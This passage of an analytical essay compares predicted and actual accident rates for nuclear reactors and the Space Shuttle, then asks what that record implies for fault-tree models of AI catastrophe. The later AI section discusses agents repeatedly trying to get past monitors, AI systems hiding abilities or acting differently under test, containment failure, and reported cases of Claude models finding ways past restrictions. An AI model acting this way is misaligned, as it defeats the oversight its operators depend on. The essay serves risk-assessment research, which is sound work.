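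Safety margins can help even when nobody has identified the scenario. A generator on high ground survives a flood from a tsunami, a storm or a burst pipe, whether or not the analysts considered that cause. For the same reason, nuclear regulators rely on margins and defence in depth (several layers of protection) to deal with uncertainty in analyses that do not use probabilities. But a margin helps only if it addresses the right weakness. A third pump would not help if an operator switched off all three, but a larger reserve of water would give the rest of the crew more time to notice the mistake.

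## How far predicted accident rates differed from the record

Operating experience provides a check on what a PRA leaves out, which can't be seen in the PRA's own results. If the list of accident sequences is nearly complete and the probabilities are about right, accidents and near misses should happen about as often as the total implies. Serious accidents in nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle were, by the best estimates, roughly 4 to 10 times as likely as a competent PRA would have indicated. For American reactors in the 1970s, the gap looked much larger.

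### Precursors at American reactors

Lewis and his colleagues urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1978 to analyse precursors with the methods of the Reactor Safety Study. That work began in June 1979, less than three months after the Three Mile Island accident. Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, screened about 19,400 reports of unusual events at American plants from 1969 to 1979. They examined 529 in detail and classed 169 as precursors.

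For each precursor, the study drew an event tree and estimated the probability that severe core damage would have followed, given what had already gone wrong. If the event was a disturbance, such as a loss of feedwater, the study estimated how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail. If a test had found a safety system out of order, it estimated how likely a disturbance was before anyone repaired the system. The study classed 52 precursors as significant, meaning that the estimated probability of severe core damage was at least 1 in 1,000. About 38% of these involved human error.

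Three Mile Island had a probability of 1 because the damage happened. The Browns Ferry fire came next at 0.39, followed by the instrument power failure at Rancho Seco at 0.25. Several of the next events were common-cause failures of backup feedwater pumps. Clogged strainers disabled the pumps at two plants, and at a third, workers overtightened the packing around the shafts of all three pumps.

To estimate an accident rate, the analysts added up the probabilities for events that had begun with a real disturbance and divided the total by the 432 reactor-years of operation. After roughly correcting for double counting, they estimated 1.7 to 4.5 severe core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. The Reactor Safety Study had estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, or 0.05 per 1,000, so the new estimate was 34 to 90 times as high.

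The individual estimates for initiating events and safety system failures mostly agreed with those in the Reactor Safety Study within a factor of ten. For losses of outside power, the two estimates were almost identical, at 0.041 and 0.04 per year. The main exceptions were backup feedwater in pressurized-water reactors and the system that lowers the pressure in boiling-water reactors.

The Reactor Safety Study seems to have been much better at estimating how often individual failures happen than how often they happen together. In each of the three largest events, one cause led to several failures: a misleading gauge, a cable fire and a faulty power supply. These events contribute 1.64 expected accidents, or 3.8 of the 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. They fit this explanation better than the alternative, which is that errors in the individual estimates multiplied. If a sequence needs three failures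 and each estimate is four times too low, the result is 64 times too low, so agreement within a factor of ten is not very close.

Without those three events, the upper estimate would be about 0.7 per 1,000 reactor-years, still 14 times the Reactor Safety Study's figure. However, that estimate is based entirely on accidents that could have happened but did not.

### Disputes over the estimate

The precursor study's foreword warns that the meaning and limits of the calculation were unclear, that some event reports were incomplete, and that most of the event trees were generic. According to the preface, the result of 4.5 per 1,000 could be too low by a factor of two or three, or too high by a factor of ten or a hundred. Dividing it by a hundred gives almost exactly the Reactor Safety Study's figure, so the preface suggests that the two may not differ significantly.

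Purple, a licensing official at the Commission, sent a summary to the boards deciding on licences for new plants (*Board Notification*, 1982). He told them that the study did not represent the Commission's position and that modifications the Commission had already required should remove about 85% of the risk. The three largest events accounted for a similar share.

Minarick and Kukielka worked for a contractor, Science Applications, which set up its own review of their report after complaints from government and industry. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983), in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, found the screening and ranking reasonable but advised readers to treat the accident rate only as an indicator of past performance. They saw no real meaning in comparing it with the result of a PRA for one plant. However, they thought the precursors could be used to test whether a PRA was complete,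 and mentioned a 1979 loss of feedwater at the Oyster Creek plant that was missing from the plant's unpublished PRA.

Basin and colleagues reproduce the ranking's 26 highest precursors. The list includes a pump problem at Davis-Besse in December 1977 but, surprisingly, not the stuck relief valve at the same plant that September. That event most resembled the Three Mile Island accident, yet it fell outside the top 26 in a ranking by closeness to core damage made after the accident.

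The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the power companies had set up, replied for the industry. It recalculated the precursors and got lower probabilities in all but one case. It put the chance of core damage below 0.0036 instead of 0.39 for Browns Ferry, and below 0.00036 instead of 0.25 for Rancho Seco. The Reactor Safety Study had put the figure for the Browns Ferry fire at 0.003. The highest and lowest of the three estimates for that fire therefore differed by more than a factor of 100, although all three groups of analysts knew how the accident had unfolded.

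Much of this kind of disagreement is about repairs. The precursor study assumed that staff would restore a failed system nine times out of ten if they could do it easily from the control room, and half the time if they had to go to the equipment. Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues (1984) tested the effect of such assumptions in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, a sequel covering 1980 and 1981. They estimated 0.16 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years for those two years, but the figure would have been 2.8 if nobody had attempted any repairs.

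Cottrell and his co-authors also examined the double counting. If a backup system fails by chance in one disturbance out of a hundred, the method counts that event as a near miss but also assigns a small probability of the same failure to each of the other 99, in which the system worked. They thought this inflated the estimate by a factor of 1.5 to 3.7, and that the lower figure was more realistic. Their revised rate for 1969–1979, before correcting for double counting, was 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years.

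Dividing one accident by 432 reactor-years gives the same rate. Accepting all of the industry's recalculated figures would remove almost everything that the near misses contributed to the total, but Three Mile Island alone would still leave a rate 46 times the Reactor Safety Study's.

### Testing the Reactor Safety Study against the accidents

A simpler test uses only the accidents. If core melts occur at random with frequency *f* per reactor-year, the chance of at least one in *n* reactor-years is

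$$P = 1 - e^{-fn}$$

With *f* at the Reactor Safety Study's central estimate of 1 in 20,000 and *n* at 432, the chance of an accident by 1979 was about 2%. At the study's upper limit, about 1 in 4,000, the chance was about 10%, so an accident would not have been very surprising.

The two studies measure slightly different things. The sequel defines "potential severe core damage" as a state in which cooling falls below the level known to prevent damage. Actual core damage is less likely than that, and a core melt is less likely still, so the definitions explain some of the gap between the precursor estimates and the Reactor Safety Study. They do not affect the simpler test, because fuel at Three Mile Island did melt.

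The precursor estimates are also means, while the Reactor Safety Study's figure is a median, the value that the true frequency is equally likely to be above or below. The mean is higher when uncertainty spans a large range. If the study's limits mark the middle 90% of a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the mean is about 1.6 times the median. Using the study's mean instead would reduce the gap from 34–90 times to about 21–56 times.

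The choice of period makes a larger difference. The precursor study covered a period that ended a few months after the accident, and its authors had a special reason to study those years. A longer record is fairer:

| Record | Core melts | Chance of at least this many at 1 in 20,000 | At 1 in 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1969–1979 (432 reactor-years) | 1 | 2% | 10% |
| United States, to about 2018 (4,300 reactor-years) | 1 | 19% | 66% |
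| World, to about 2018 (15,000 reactor-years) | 3 accidents | 4% | 72% |
| World, to about 2018 (15,000 reactor-years) | 5 reactor cores | 0.1% | 32% |

The American accident record is compatible with the Reactor Safety Study's predictions. The worldwide record fits the study's upper limit much better than its central estimate, but that record includes reactors the study was not meant to describe, above all the Soviet design at Chernobyl.

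*WASH-1400* (1981), a short paper in *Nuclear Technology* that was an early defence of the study, reached a similar conclusion about the size of the possible error. It argued from operating experience that the study's median could be too low by at most a factor of four. One of its three data sets included U.S. Navy reactors, which differ from commercial ones, so that limit was hard to apply to power plants at the time.

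### Three accidents or five melted cores

Benjamin and colleagues got the same factor of four from the worldwide accident record. They counted three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 5,000 reactor-years. That is four times the rate in the Reactor Safety Study. Two of the accidents happened in the first 4,000 reactor-years, which gives one per 2,000, or ten times the study's rate. They therefore put the true risk at the time of the study at 4 to 10 times its estimate. The factor of ten is weaker because it is based on only two accidents and leaves out the long period without a core melt that followed them.

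Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, counted five core melts, treating the three at Fukushima as separate events. This gives a rate of 3.3 core melts per 10,000 reactor-years, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 10. This rate is about 7 times the Reactor Safety Study's figure, and the interval runs from 2 to 20 times that figure.

Counting melted cores is the right way to estimate the average rate, because the study's figure was for a single reactor. But one flood caused all three melts at Fukushima, so they are not independent evidence. If Fukushima counts as one accident, there were three independent accidents, and the 95% interval for the frequency runs from 0.8 to 12 times the study's figure. The record suggests that this figure was several times too low, but does not quite rule out that it was correct.

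Benjamin and his co-authors sorted the accidents by cause and held that only Fukushima came from a known risk, because the Reactor Safety Study had left out the control-room weaknesses behind Three Mile Island, and operator errors like those at Chernobyl were outside the scope of existing analyses. One accident from a known risk in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the study's 1 in 20,000, so on this account the study was about right for the risks it covered. The argument is fragile because it depends on a single accident. TEPCO's PRAs had left out tsunamis, so it is odd to count Fukushima as a known risk.

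Predictions for particular plants can be much further off than the worldwide average. TEPCO published a predicted accident rate for Fukushima Daiichi of one in a million per reactor-year. If disastrous tsunamis occur there about once in a thousand years, as later hazard calculations suggest, that rate was about a thousand times too low.

### Whether reactors became safer

The rate of the 1970s did not continue. American reactors ran for about 3,440 reactor-years from 1980 to the late 2010s. At one accident per 432 reactor-years, they would have had about eight more core melts, but they had none. At the Reactor Safety Study's rate, the chance of no accidents in that time was 84%, and at four times that rate it was still 50%. The absence of core melts is therefore good evidence of improvement since the 1970s, but it does little to show which of the lower estimates is right.

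Precursors provide more data. The accident rate estimated from them for 1980 and 1981 was 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years, a fourteenth of the revised estimate for the previous decade. Precursors occurred about as often per reactor-year as before, but they were less serious. The drop depends heavily on the absence of any event as serious as the three worst of the 1970s. Even if the underlying rate of such events had not changed, the chance of none in those two years would have been about 40%.

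Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, a history of the Commission's precursor programme, lists only three precursors from 1987 to 1997 with a core-damage probability of 1 in 1,000 or more, compared with 52 in the 1970s. He warns against reading a trend into these figures, because the programme repeatedly changed its selection rules and models. In 1990 it analysed 28 precursors and set aside another 53 potentially significant events that the analysts could not practically assess.

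Wheatley and colleagues combined precursors with accidents to compare different parts of the world:

| Region | Reactor-years | Core-damage rate per 10,000 reactor-years | Part due to the major accidents and related events |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, whole record | 4,300 | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| United States, since 1980 | 3,440 | 0.6 | none |
| Northern and western Europe, Canada | 5,500 | 1.1 | none |
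| Japan, South Korea, India | 2,800 | 13.5 | 12.1 |
| Eastern Europe | 2,300 | 9.1 | 4.3 |

The figures for reactors outside the United States are very rough because they come from converting each event's rating on an international severity scale into a probability. For American reactors, the paper reports a roughly hundredfold drop after Three Mile Island and attributes it to the changes that followed. It finds that recent experience supports PRA estimates below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year.

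This support is less independent than it looks, because a precursor's probability comes from a PRA model of what else could have gone wrong. If the model overstates a safeguard's reliability, it also understates how serious the near miss was. In the Asian row, ordinary precursors also gave little sign of the flood that dominated the region's risk. Without the events of the 2011 tsunami, the rate for Japan, South Korea and India would have been 1.4, close to western Europe's.

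### Recalculating the risk of early Shuttle flights

In 2011, Teri Hamlin and other NASA analysts took the agency's latest PRA of the Shuttle, which included everything learned in thirty years of flights, and changed it to match the design at earlier dates. *Shuttle Risk Progression* reports the resulting estimates of what the risk had really been at each stage.

The estimated risk of losing the Space Shuttle on its first flight, in 1981, was 1 in 12, about 8,000 times the 1 in 100,000 that NASA's managers believed a few years later. Orr (2015), an analysis of errors in the Shuttle's flight software, cites a 1 in 600 chance that such an error would destroy the vehicle during that first ascent and that the ejection seats would not save the crew. This small part of the risk alone was more than a hundred times management's figure for the total.

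The shuttle's accident risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. It fell by about 40% after the redesign that followed Challenger, rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam, and fell by about 35% after Columbia. By the end of the programme, the risk was almost ten times lower than at the start.

The recalculated figures may be somewhat high. If the risk was 1 in 12 per flight, NASA had only a 12% chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without a loss. But NASA may have been lucky, and 12% is not low enough to reject the estimate.

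Benjamin and his co-authors used the same model to estimate what a good PRA would have found before the accidents. They kept most scenarios unchanged, but for the two behind the accidents, booster failure and debris strikes during ascent, they replaced the high early probabilities with the much lower present-day values. The resulting "known risk" curve starts at about 1 in 45. The total risk was about 5 times the known risk just before Challenger's last flight, and about 3 times by the 87th flight.

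The curve describes a hypothetical assessment, and Weatherwax's actual estimate of 1 in 35 was higher. The calculation also assumes that analysts before 1986 would have rated the O-rings as safe as the redesigned joint. The factor would be below 5 if they had taken the damaged seals seriously and assigned them a much higher probability of failure, and far larger if they had shared management's confidence.

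### Margins for unknown risks

From these comparisons and the histories of several rockets, Benjamin and his co-authors derived a safety margin to add to a PRA's result before comparing it with a safety target. They express the margin as a ratio *r* of the unknown or underrated risk to the known risk. Since the ratio leaves out the known part, the total is

$$\text{total risk} = \text{known risk} \times (1 + r)$$

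A margin of 4 therefore means a total five times the PRA's figure.

| Suggested *r* | Total as a multiple of the PRA's figure | Kind of system | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | at least 125 uses, with a risk that has levelled off | mature rockets and the late Shuttle |
| about 1 | 2 | new, but with familiar technology and little time pressure | Delta rocket |
| about 2 | 3 | moderate time pressure, with cost and schedule as important as safety | Atlas rocket |
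| about 4 | 5 | new technology, strong time pressure, with cost or schedule as important as safety | Space Shuttle |
| up to 9 | 10 | new technology and extreme time pressure | Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets |

The Delta did well partly because engineers had learned from its predecessor, the Thor, which failed in 5 of its first 10 launches. They replaced the unreliable parts before the first Delta flew. For all four programmes, the total risk fell by half after about 40 flights, mainly because each failure revealed a problem that engineers could then fix. A margin of this kind is therefore largest for a new system and shrinks as operators learn from failures.

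The owner of the two-pump plant could add the margin to the original estimate of 0.00011. A ratio of 4 would raise the estimate to 0.00055, about half the true figure of 0.00111. Reaching the true figure would require a ratio of about 9, the largest in the table, although a pump system has neither new technology nor extreme time pressure. The margin would also leave the ranking unchanged.

The categories also come from very few programmes, mostly rockets, and the paper described each programme's management and time pressure after its outcome was known. The table is most useful as evidence that new systems have often been several times as dangerous as their known risks implied. It is much weaker evidence that a particular project deserves a 2 rather than a 4.

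### Selection, hindsight and success

Three Mile Island, Challenger and Fukushima are famous because they were unexpected disasters, so they cannot show how often PRAs go wrong. Shocking accidents would happen even if the estimates were accurate. If each of the world's 400 or so reactors had a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt per year, one would melt about every 50 years. Investigators would then find ignored warnings at that plant, as they probably would at many plants where nothing happened, and the PRA's low estimate would look wrong.

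Precursors are a better test of completeness because the analysts chose them by written criteria from thousands of reports, most of them about events that never became famous. In the sequel for 1980 and 1981, over 40% of the core-damage estimate for pressurized-water reactors came from events that PRAs did not usually model. At the Millstone plant in Connecticut, for example, an operator mistakenly cut off a battery-backed power supply, disabling the control-room alarms and several circuit breakers. Staff restored it after 50 seconds. If they had taken ten seconds longer, a relay would have acted, and the plant would have lost all its main power when a diesel generator failed a few minutes afterwards.

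Models improved after that, but Wheatley and his co-authors report that 30% of the significant American precursors from 2000 to 2010 were still missing from the Commission's PRA models. These percentages may be slightly inflated, because one of the original criteria for selecting events was that they had departed from the plant's design assumptions. They are still the best available evidence that PRAs regularly miss some real sequences, even in years without a famous accident.

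PRA analysts had correctly identified the main kind of accident in boiling-water reactors, even if they missed some of the ways it could start. Losses of feedwater and the failures that followed accounted for 82% of the core-damage estimate from the 1980–1981 precursors. Two surveys of PRAs had put their share at 61% and 69%.

Accidents that a PRA helped prevent are hard to count, because once the owner fixes a weakness, nobody can prove that it would have caused an accident. Owners dealt with the check valves that the Reactor Safety Study had identified as a leading danger, and none of the five core melts was caused by an interfacing-system leak. At the Beznau plant in Switzerland, the owners spent about half a billion dollars on protected safety systems, and the calculated core damage frequency fell sharply. Fixes like these lower the accident rate, which makes the original estimate look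 more accurate than it was.

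## What the record implies for fault trees of AI catastrophe

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can check an estimate of its probability against a record of accidents. Several groups have still built fault trees and scenario models of how AI could cause serious harm, using methods that go back to the Reactor Safety Study. The history of reactors and the Space Shuttle gives good reason to distrust such a model when it produces a very low total probability, but much less reason to dismiss a high one or to stop using the models to look for weak points.

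### A fault tree without probabilities

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew an early tree of this kind. Its top event is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, meaning an AI significantly more intelligent than people in all respects. Six conditions must all hold:

1. An AI can become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself.
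2. People build a "seed" AI that can start this process.
3. Efforts to contain the AI fail.
4. People's efforts to give it safe goals fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Lower layers break down some of these conditions. For example, the seed AI could be a new design or a digital emulation of a human brain. Barrett and Baum added a branch labelled "other" where other possibilities might exist.

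They gave no probabilities because they considered many of them too uncertain. Invented figures show how much the combined probability would depend on the analyst's assumptions. If each of the six conditions has a 10% chance of holding and all are independent, the combined probability is one in a million, although no single condition looks very unlikely. But one mistaken theory of how AI systems behave could defeat containment, safe goals and deterrence together. If those three failures are a single event with a 10% chance, the combined probability is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

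The logic of the tree is uncertain too. Barrett and Baum list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into an AI before launch. They don't know whether any one of these would be enough or whether all four are necessary, so they label the gate "AND/OR?". If each measure independently has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that safety fails is 0.01% when one working measure is enough and 34% when all four have to work. Their description of containment is similarly ambiguous, joining its two parts with "or" in one sentence and "and" in the next. Nuclear analysts could usually settle such questions by tracing a plant's pipes and wires.

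### Models that estimate likelihood

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, ask assessors to start from an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, and the tools and access it has. The assessors trace how these could lead to harm and also work backward from possible harms. They assign likelihood and severity to broad bands, because precise figures would require data that do not exist, and the results go into a report card. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, quote the suggested formula for likelihood:

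$$P(\text{harmful scenario}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misused} \mid \text{exists}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misused})$$

The vertical bar means "given that", so each estimate should take account of the earlier steps. This avoids assuming that the steps are independent, provided that assessors consider each one in light of the others.

Other analysts estimate every step of an attack separately. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The expected yearly damage from each kind is

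$$\text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

Because the factors multiply, modest help from AI can add up. A 50% increase in all four would raise the damage fivefold.

The analysts estimate an attack's probability of success by dividing it into steps, such as getting into a network and running malicious code there. An AND gate requires every step to succeed, and an OR gate allows the attacker to try several methods. A CHOICE gate applies when trying one method rules out the others, for example because it would expose the attacker.

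The analysts first estimated the risk without AI from past attacks. They then used two benchmarks, each a set of 40 hacking tasks, to estimate how much AI adds. For a series of increasingly difficult tasks, they asked how likely attackers would be to complete a given step if an AI could solve every task up to that one. Nine security experts answered for one of the nine scenarios. The analysts also used language models in the role of experts to produce estimates at scale. A simulation then drew repeatedly from the ranges of estimates to produce a range for yearly damage.

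Murray and colleagues estimated in their cyber report that the best AI systems at the time raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. They present the work as a first attempt and advise against using its exact numbers for decisions.

| Model | What goes in | How events combine | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Baum | published ideas about superintelligence | AND, OR and undecided gates | a diagram without probabilities |
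| Wisakanto and colleagues | features of an AI system, test results, expert judgment | causal paths with conditional steps | bands of likelihood and severity |
| Murray and colleagues | past attacks, benchmark tasks, estimates by experts and language models | AND, OR and CHOICE gates, then simulation | a range for yearly damage in dollars |

### Gaps that the modellers acknowledge

In 2026 a workshop of 22 experts discussed what these models lack. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover a small part of what could go wrong. It also reports that most models assume their parameters are independent, which is rarely justified. Murray and Wisakanto co-wrote the paper, so the criticism comes partly from people who built the models.

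Dependence between parameters is laborious to model. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that could be related, and one with ten has 45. Experts would have to estimate those relationships with even less data than they have for the parameters.

The cyber models also show how scenarios are left out. The types of attacker, target and attack in the method's own examples can be combined in 560 ways, and the analysts modelled nine. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past, removed those that seemed unrealistic, and kept only those in which they expected AI to help noticeably. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a bias toward familiar scenarios but argue that new ones probably make up a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. That argument is reasonable for a one-year estimate of ordinary cybercrime, but weaker for a model of catastrophe, where a rare scenario could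 account for most of the harm.

Fault-tree software can allow for unlisted routes with a "leak" term, a probability that the outcome occurs through a path not in the model. This term corresponds to Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. Murray and colleagues recognise the leak term's importance but set it to zero for simplicity.

In one test of the method, a security expert reviewed twelve estimated probabilities. The analysts had secretly replaced three of them, along with the reasons given, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging evidence that a reviewer can spot a wrong number, but it doesn't show that the reviewer would notice a missing step, which most people failed to do in the experiments with the car that would not start.

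Adding detail to a fault tree can make omissions worse. As Murray and colleagues point out, an expert who estimates whether a state could get into a network may draw on experience of many methods, including some that nobody has listed. Once the analyst splits the question into named methods, the estimate covers only those. An easy check would be to compare the detailed result with a direct estimate of the whole step.

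Another difficulty is that the language models used as experts gave narrower ranges than the human experts did, especially for the most capable hypothetical AI, which nobody has experience with. In the espionage scenario, the calculated risk even fell when attackers used current AI, partly because these narrower ranges lowered the average. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, since the systems producing the estimates are of the same kind as the systems being assessed.

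### The argument from past accidents

The case for distrusting a low total from an AI fault tree runs as follows:

1. Earlier PRAs missed or underrated combinations of failures that dominated the real risk.
2. The causes were novelty, dependence between failures, human action and narrow scope.
3. AI has all of these to a greater degree.
4. A low total from an AI fault tree therefore deserves little trust.

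PRAs did miss dominant combinations, but the typical error was moderate. The best estimates are that a competent PRA of a reactor or the Shuttle understated the risk by a factor of 4 to 10, although the error at a particular plant could be far larger, as at Fukushima. Touzet and colleagues treat Three Mile Island as support for PRA, because probabilistic methods were well suited to modelling that kind of accident. This is fair to the method, since analysts later drew a usable tree for the accident. But the Reactor Safety Study had not drawn one, and having a suitable method does not ensure that anyone applies it to the right plant.

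Novelty is the weakest of the proposed explanations for the missed cut sets. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that organisations knew about the hazards behind famous disasters and failed to act on them. Much of the history fits this account. Engineers had seen the Shuttle's booster joint open under pressure, operators at Davis-Besse had shut off emergency cooling water before operators at Three Mile Island did, and TEPCO had calculated that a tsunami could be about as high as the one that flooded Fukushima.

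Kroll and colleagues also argue that AI is neither as new nor as hard to assess as people often suppose. If they are right, an AI assessment is more likely to fail because knowledge of a hazard never reached the risk model than because nobody could have imagined the hazard. Analysts can address this by interviewing the engineers who run the systems and reading their incident reports. However, Kroll and colleagues also find that the conditions that hid earlier hazards, such as constant rush and a reluctance to hear bad news, are widespread in the technology industry. Their objection therefore changes the reason for distrusting a low total but does not make the total more reliable.

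They do not defend fault trees for superintelligence either, because they reject all questions about hypothetical future inventions. The accidents they discuss show that ordinary organisational failures can cause disasters, but not that a much more capable AI would present no new hazards.

### Dependence, action and scope in AI systems

The other three causes carry over better. Developers can run many copies of one AI model, and every copy has the same weaknesses, much as the same poor maintenance affected both breakers at Salem. Abilities also tend to improve together. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a model that is good at writing malicious software and therefore probably good at evading detection, which makes two steps of an attack easier at once.

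The number of attackers is also related to their chance of success, because an easier attack attracts more people. The models of Murray and colleagues do not include this relationship. Suppose two situations are equally likely, one with 100 attackers who each succeed 2% of the time and one with 1,000 who each succeed 20% of the time. If each attacker tries once, the expected number of successes is 101. Multiplying the average number of attackers by the average success rate gives about 60, which is 40% too low.

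Dependence also matters when several AI agents check an action before it goes ahead. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found that agents in teams checked less. Suppose an agent working alone misses a dangerous action one time in ten. Multiplying the rates for three such agents, as the Reactor Safety Study did for control room operators, gives 1 in 1,000. If being in a team doubles each agent's error rate, the result is 1 in 125, even with independent errors. If the errors also have the "high" level of dependence that analysts use for human crews, it is about 1 in 14. The rates are invented, but they show why an analyst should measure how often the whole team fails instead of testing one agent and cubing the result.

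Harmful actions are harder to list for an AI agent than for a reactor operator. The control room at Three Mile Island had a large but fixed set of switches, whereas an agent that can write programs and use websites has no such limit. Many of the scenarios also involve people who are trying to cause harm, whose actions are not errors. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that listing every scenario is very difficult because AI is general-purpose, and they recommend concentrating on the scenarios that contribute most to the risk. An analyst needs some idea of the contributions to do that, which brings back the problem of screening by first impression.

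AI is easier to study than reactors in one way, because developers can run the same system thousands of times under controlled conditions, whereas melting a hundred reactor cores would be too expensive. Such tests should reveal frequent mistakes. They are less informative about a system that hides its abilities or one that behaves differently when it recognises a test. The workshop participants raised the second concern.

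### Safeguards against something that adapts

Wisakanto and colleagues consider AI fundamentally different from most engineered systems because it can discover failure paths that its designers did not anticipate. They compare modelling an AI system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Human attackers also adapt. Touzet and colleagues note that someone whose first hundred phishing attempts fail will use what they learned to design the next one.

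A safeguard that rarely fails on any single attempt can still fail against an agent that adapts and keeps trying. Suppose two independent monitors each miss 1% of forbidden actions, so that both miss one in 10,000. An agent that tries 10,000 different methods has a 63% chance of getting at least one past both monitors, and it will need fewer attempts if it learns from its failures.

Failed attempts can also expose the agent. If staff notice one in every hundred failed attempts and shut the agent down when they do, the agent's chance of ever succeeding falls to about 1%. The defender's response therefore matters as much as the monitors' error rates. A fault tree that gives each monitor a single fixed probability leaves out both the repeated attempts and the response.

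### Which way omissions change the total

If the rest of the tree stays the same, adding a missing route to catastrophe cannot lower the total, and adding a missing safeguard or recovery cannot raise it. Operators saved the reactor at Browns Ferry with equipment that an analyst might well have left out of the tree, and models of AI risk can have similar gaps. The cyber models omit defenders' responses to AI-assisted attacks. The analysts expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, but if better defences stopped half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the estimated damage would be twice the true figure. Barrett and Baum similarly assume that people could not correct an AI's goals once it had become superintelligent.

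The workshop's description of the models as lower bounds is therefore right about missing scenarios but does not hold in general. A model that omits important routes can still overestimate the total if it also omits strong defences or exaggerates the routes it includes.

A low total is nevertheless more fragile than a high one. If the listed routes have a combined probability *K* and the unlisted routes have an independent probability *U*, the total is

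$$1 - (1 - K)(1 - U)$$

The table shows the effect of a 5% chance of catastrophe through unlisted routes:

| Probability from listed routes | Total with unlisted routes | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.0% | 500 times |
| 1% | 6.0% | 6 times |
| 30% | 33.5% | 1.1 times |

Although the 5% is arbitrary, low estimates are generally more sensitive to unlisted routes than high ones. Anyone who accepts the figure of 1 in 10,000 must believe that the unlisted routes are at least as unlikely as that, but an estimate of 30% would not change much even if the assumptions about those routes were quite wrong. The formula for the chance that an argument is flawed leads to the same conclusion. At 30%, the bigger concern is that the estimates for the listed routes may be too high.

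The safety margins from rockets and reactors do not transfer directly to AI. Multiplying a 30% risk by five gives 150%, which is impossible. Multiplying a 1 in 10,000 risk by five gives a possible answer, 1 in 2,000, but the factor of five comes from machines with operating records. Engineers could study and fix those machines' failures, while an AI catastrophe might not allow a second attempt.

### Checks that do not need a catastrophe

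Nuclear analysts could look for near misses in thousands of event reports. AI has no comparable record, and Jackson and colleagues describe its near misses as poorly documented. Existing incident reports often show that something happened but not which tools or abilities the AI used. The workshop participants suggested an independent body to collect reports, modelled on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, and legal protection for companies that disclose a danger before fixing it.

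Some usable reports exist. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes unintended actions by its Claude models on real websites. In most cases the model had met a restriction and found a way past it. These events did little damage, like the 1977 event at Davis-Besse, but precursors are valuable for what they reveal about the safeguards.

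To calculate the risk of catastrophe from such events, an analyst would need to know how many times the agents had run and how likely each event was to lead to something much worse. For a reactor, the analyst could estimate that likelihood by listing the remaining pumps and valves and estimating how often each fails. But there is no agreed list of what still stands between an AI agent that has got past a restriction and a catastrophe, so any figure would be mostly guesswork.

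The events can still test one branch of a tree. Suppose a tree includes an estimate that an agent ignores a restriction once in a million runs, but the logs contain twenty cases per million. That estimate is then about twenty times too low, whatever the chance of catastrophe. The logs would have to cover all runs, because reported incidents alone don't give a rate.

Calling these events a missed scenario would require an earlier published risk analysis that should have included them and did not, and the evidence here does not include one. The nine cyber models contain nothing like these events, but those models cover attacks by people and were never meant to include an agent acting on its own. The danger was familiar in broad terms, since Barrett and Baum had already written that an AI might escape containment by means its designers had not anticipated. As with Three Mile Island, whether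 an analysis foresaw an event depends partly on how broadly one describes the event.

Analysts can also test other parts of a model directly. In an uplift study, researchers give some participants access to an AI system and measure how much better they do at a task than participants without it. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing such results with the model's estimate for the same step. For cybercrime, Murray and colleagues propose checking the model's total against yearly losses. If the model predicts ten times as much damage and losses do not change, some part of the model is wrong. Both checks are useful for the scenarios on the list, but neither can show that the list is complete.

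### Finding weak points and comparing safeguards

The argument from past accidents hardly affects the use of fault trees to find weak points. If a fault tree shows that one stolen password would disable every monitor, the developer should fix that even if the tree is incomplete. Touzet and colleagues recommend using minimal cut sets to find such weak points and to decide which scenarios to quantify first. The Reactor Safety Study's warning about check valves was useful in the same way, whatever the errors in its total risk estimate.

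Comparisons between safeguards are fairly robust too. If a safeguard lowers the probability of the listed routes from *K* to *K′* and has no effect on the unlisted ones, the true reduction in risk is

$$(K - K')(1 - U)$$

The unlisted routes reduce the benefit of every such safeguard by the same proportion, so the best one on the list remains the best. Jackson and colleagues make the related point that two models can give different estimates of the expected damage but the same answer about which of three measures would help most. That agreement is less reassuring if both models omit the same things.

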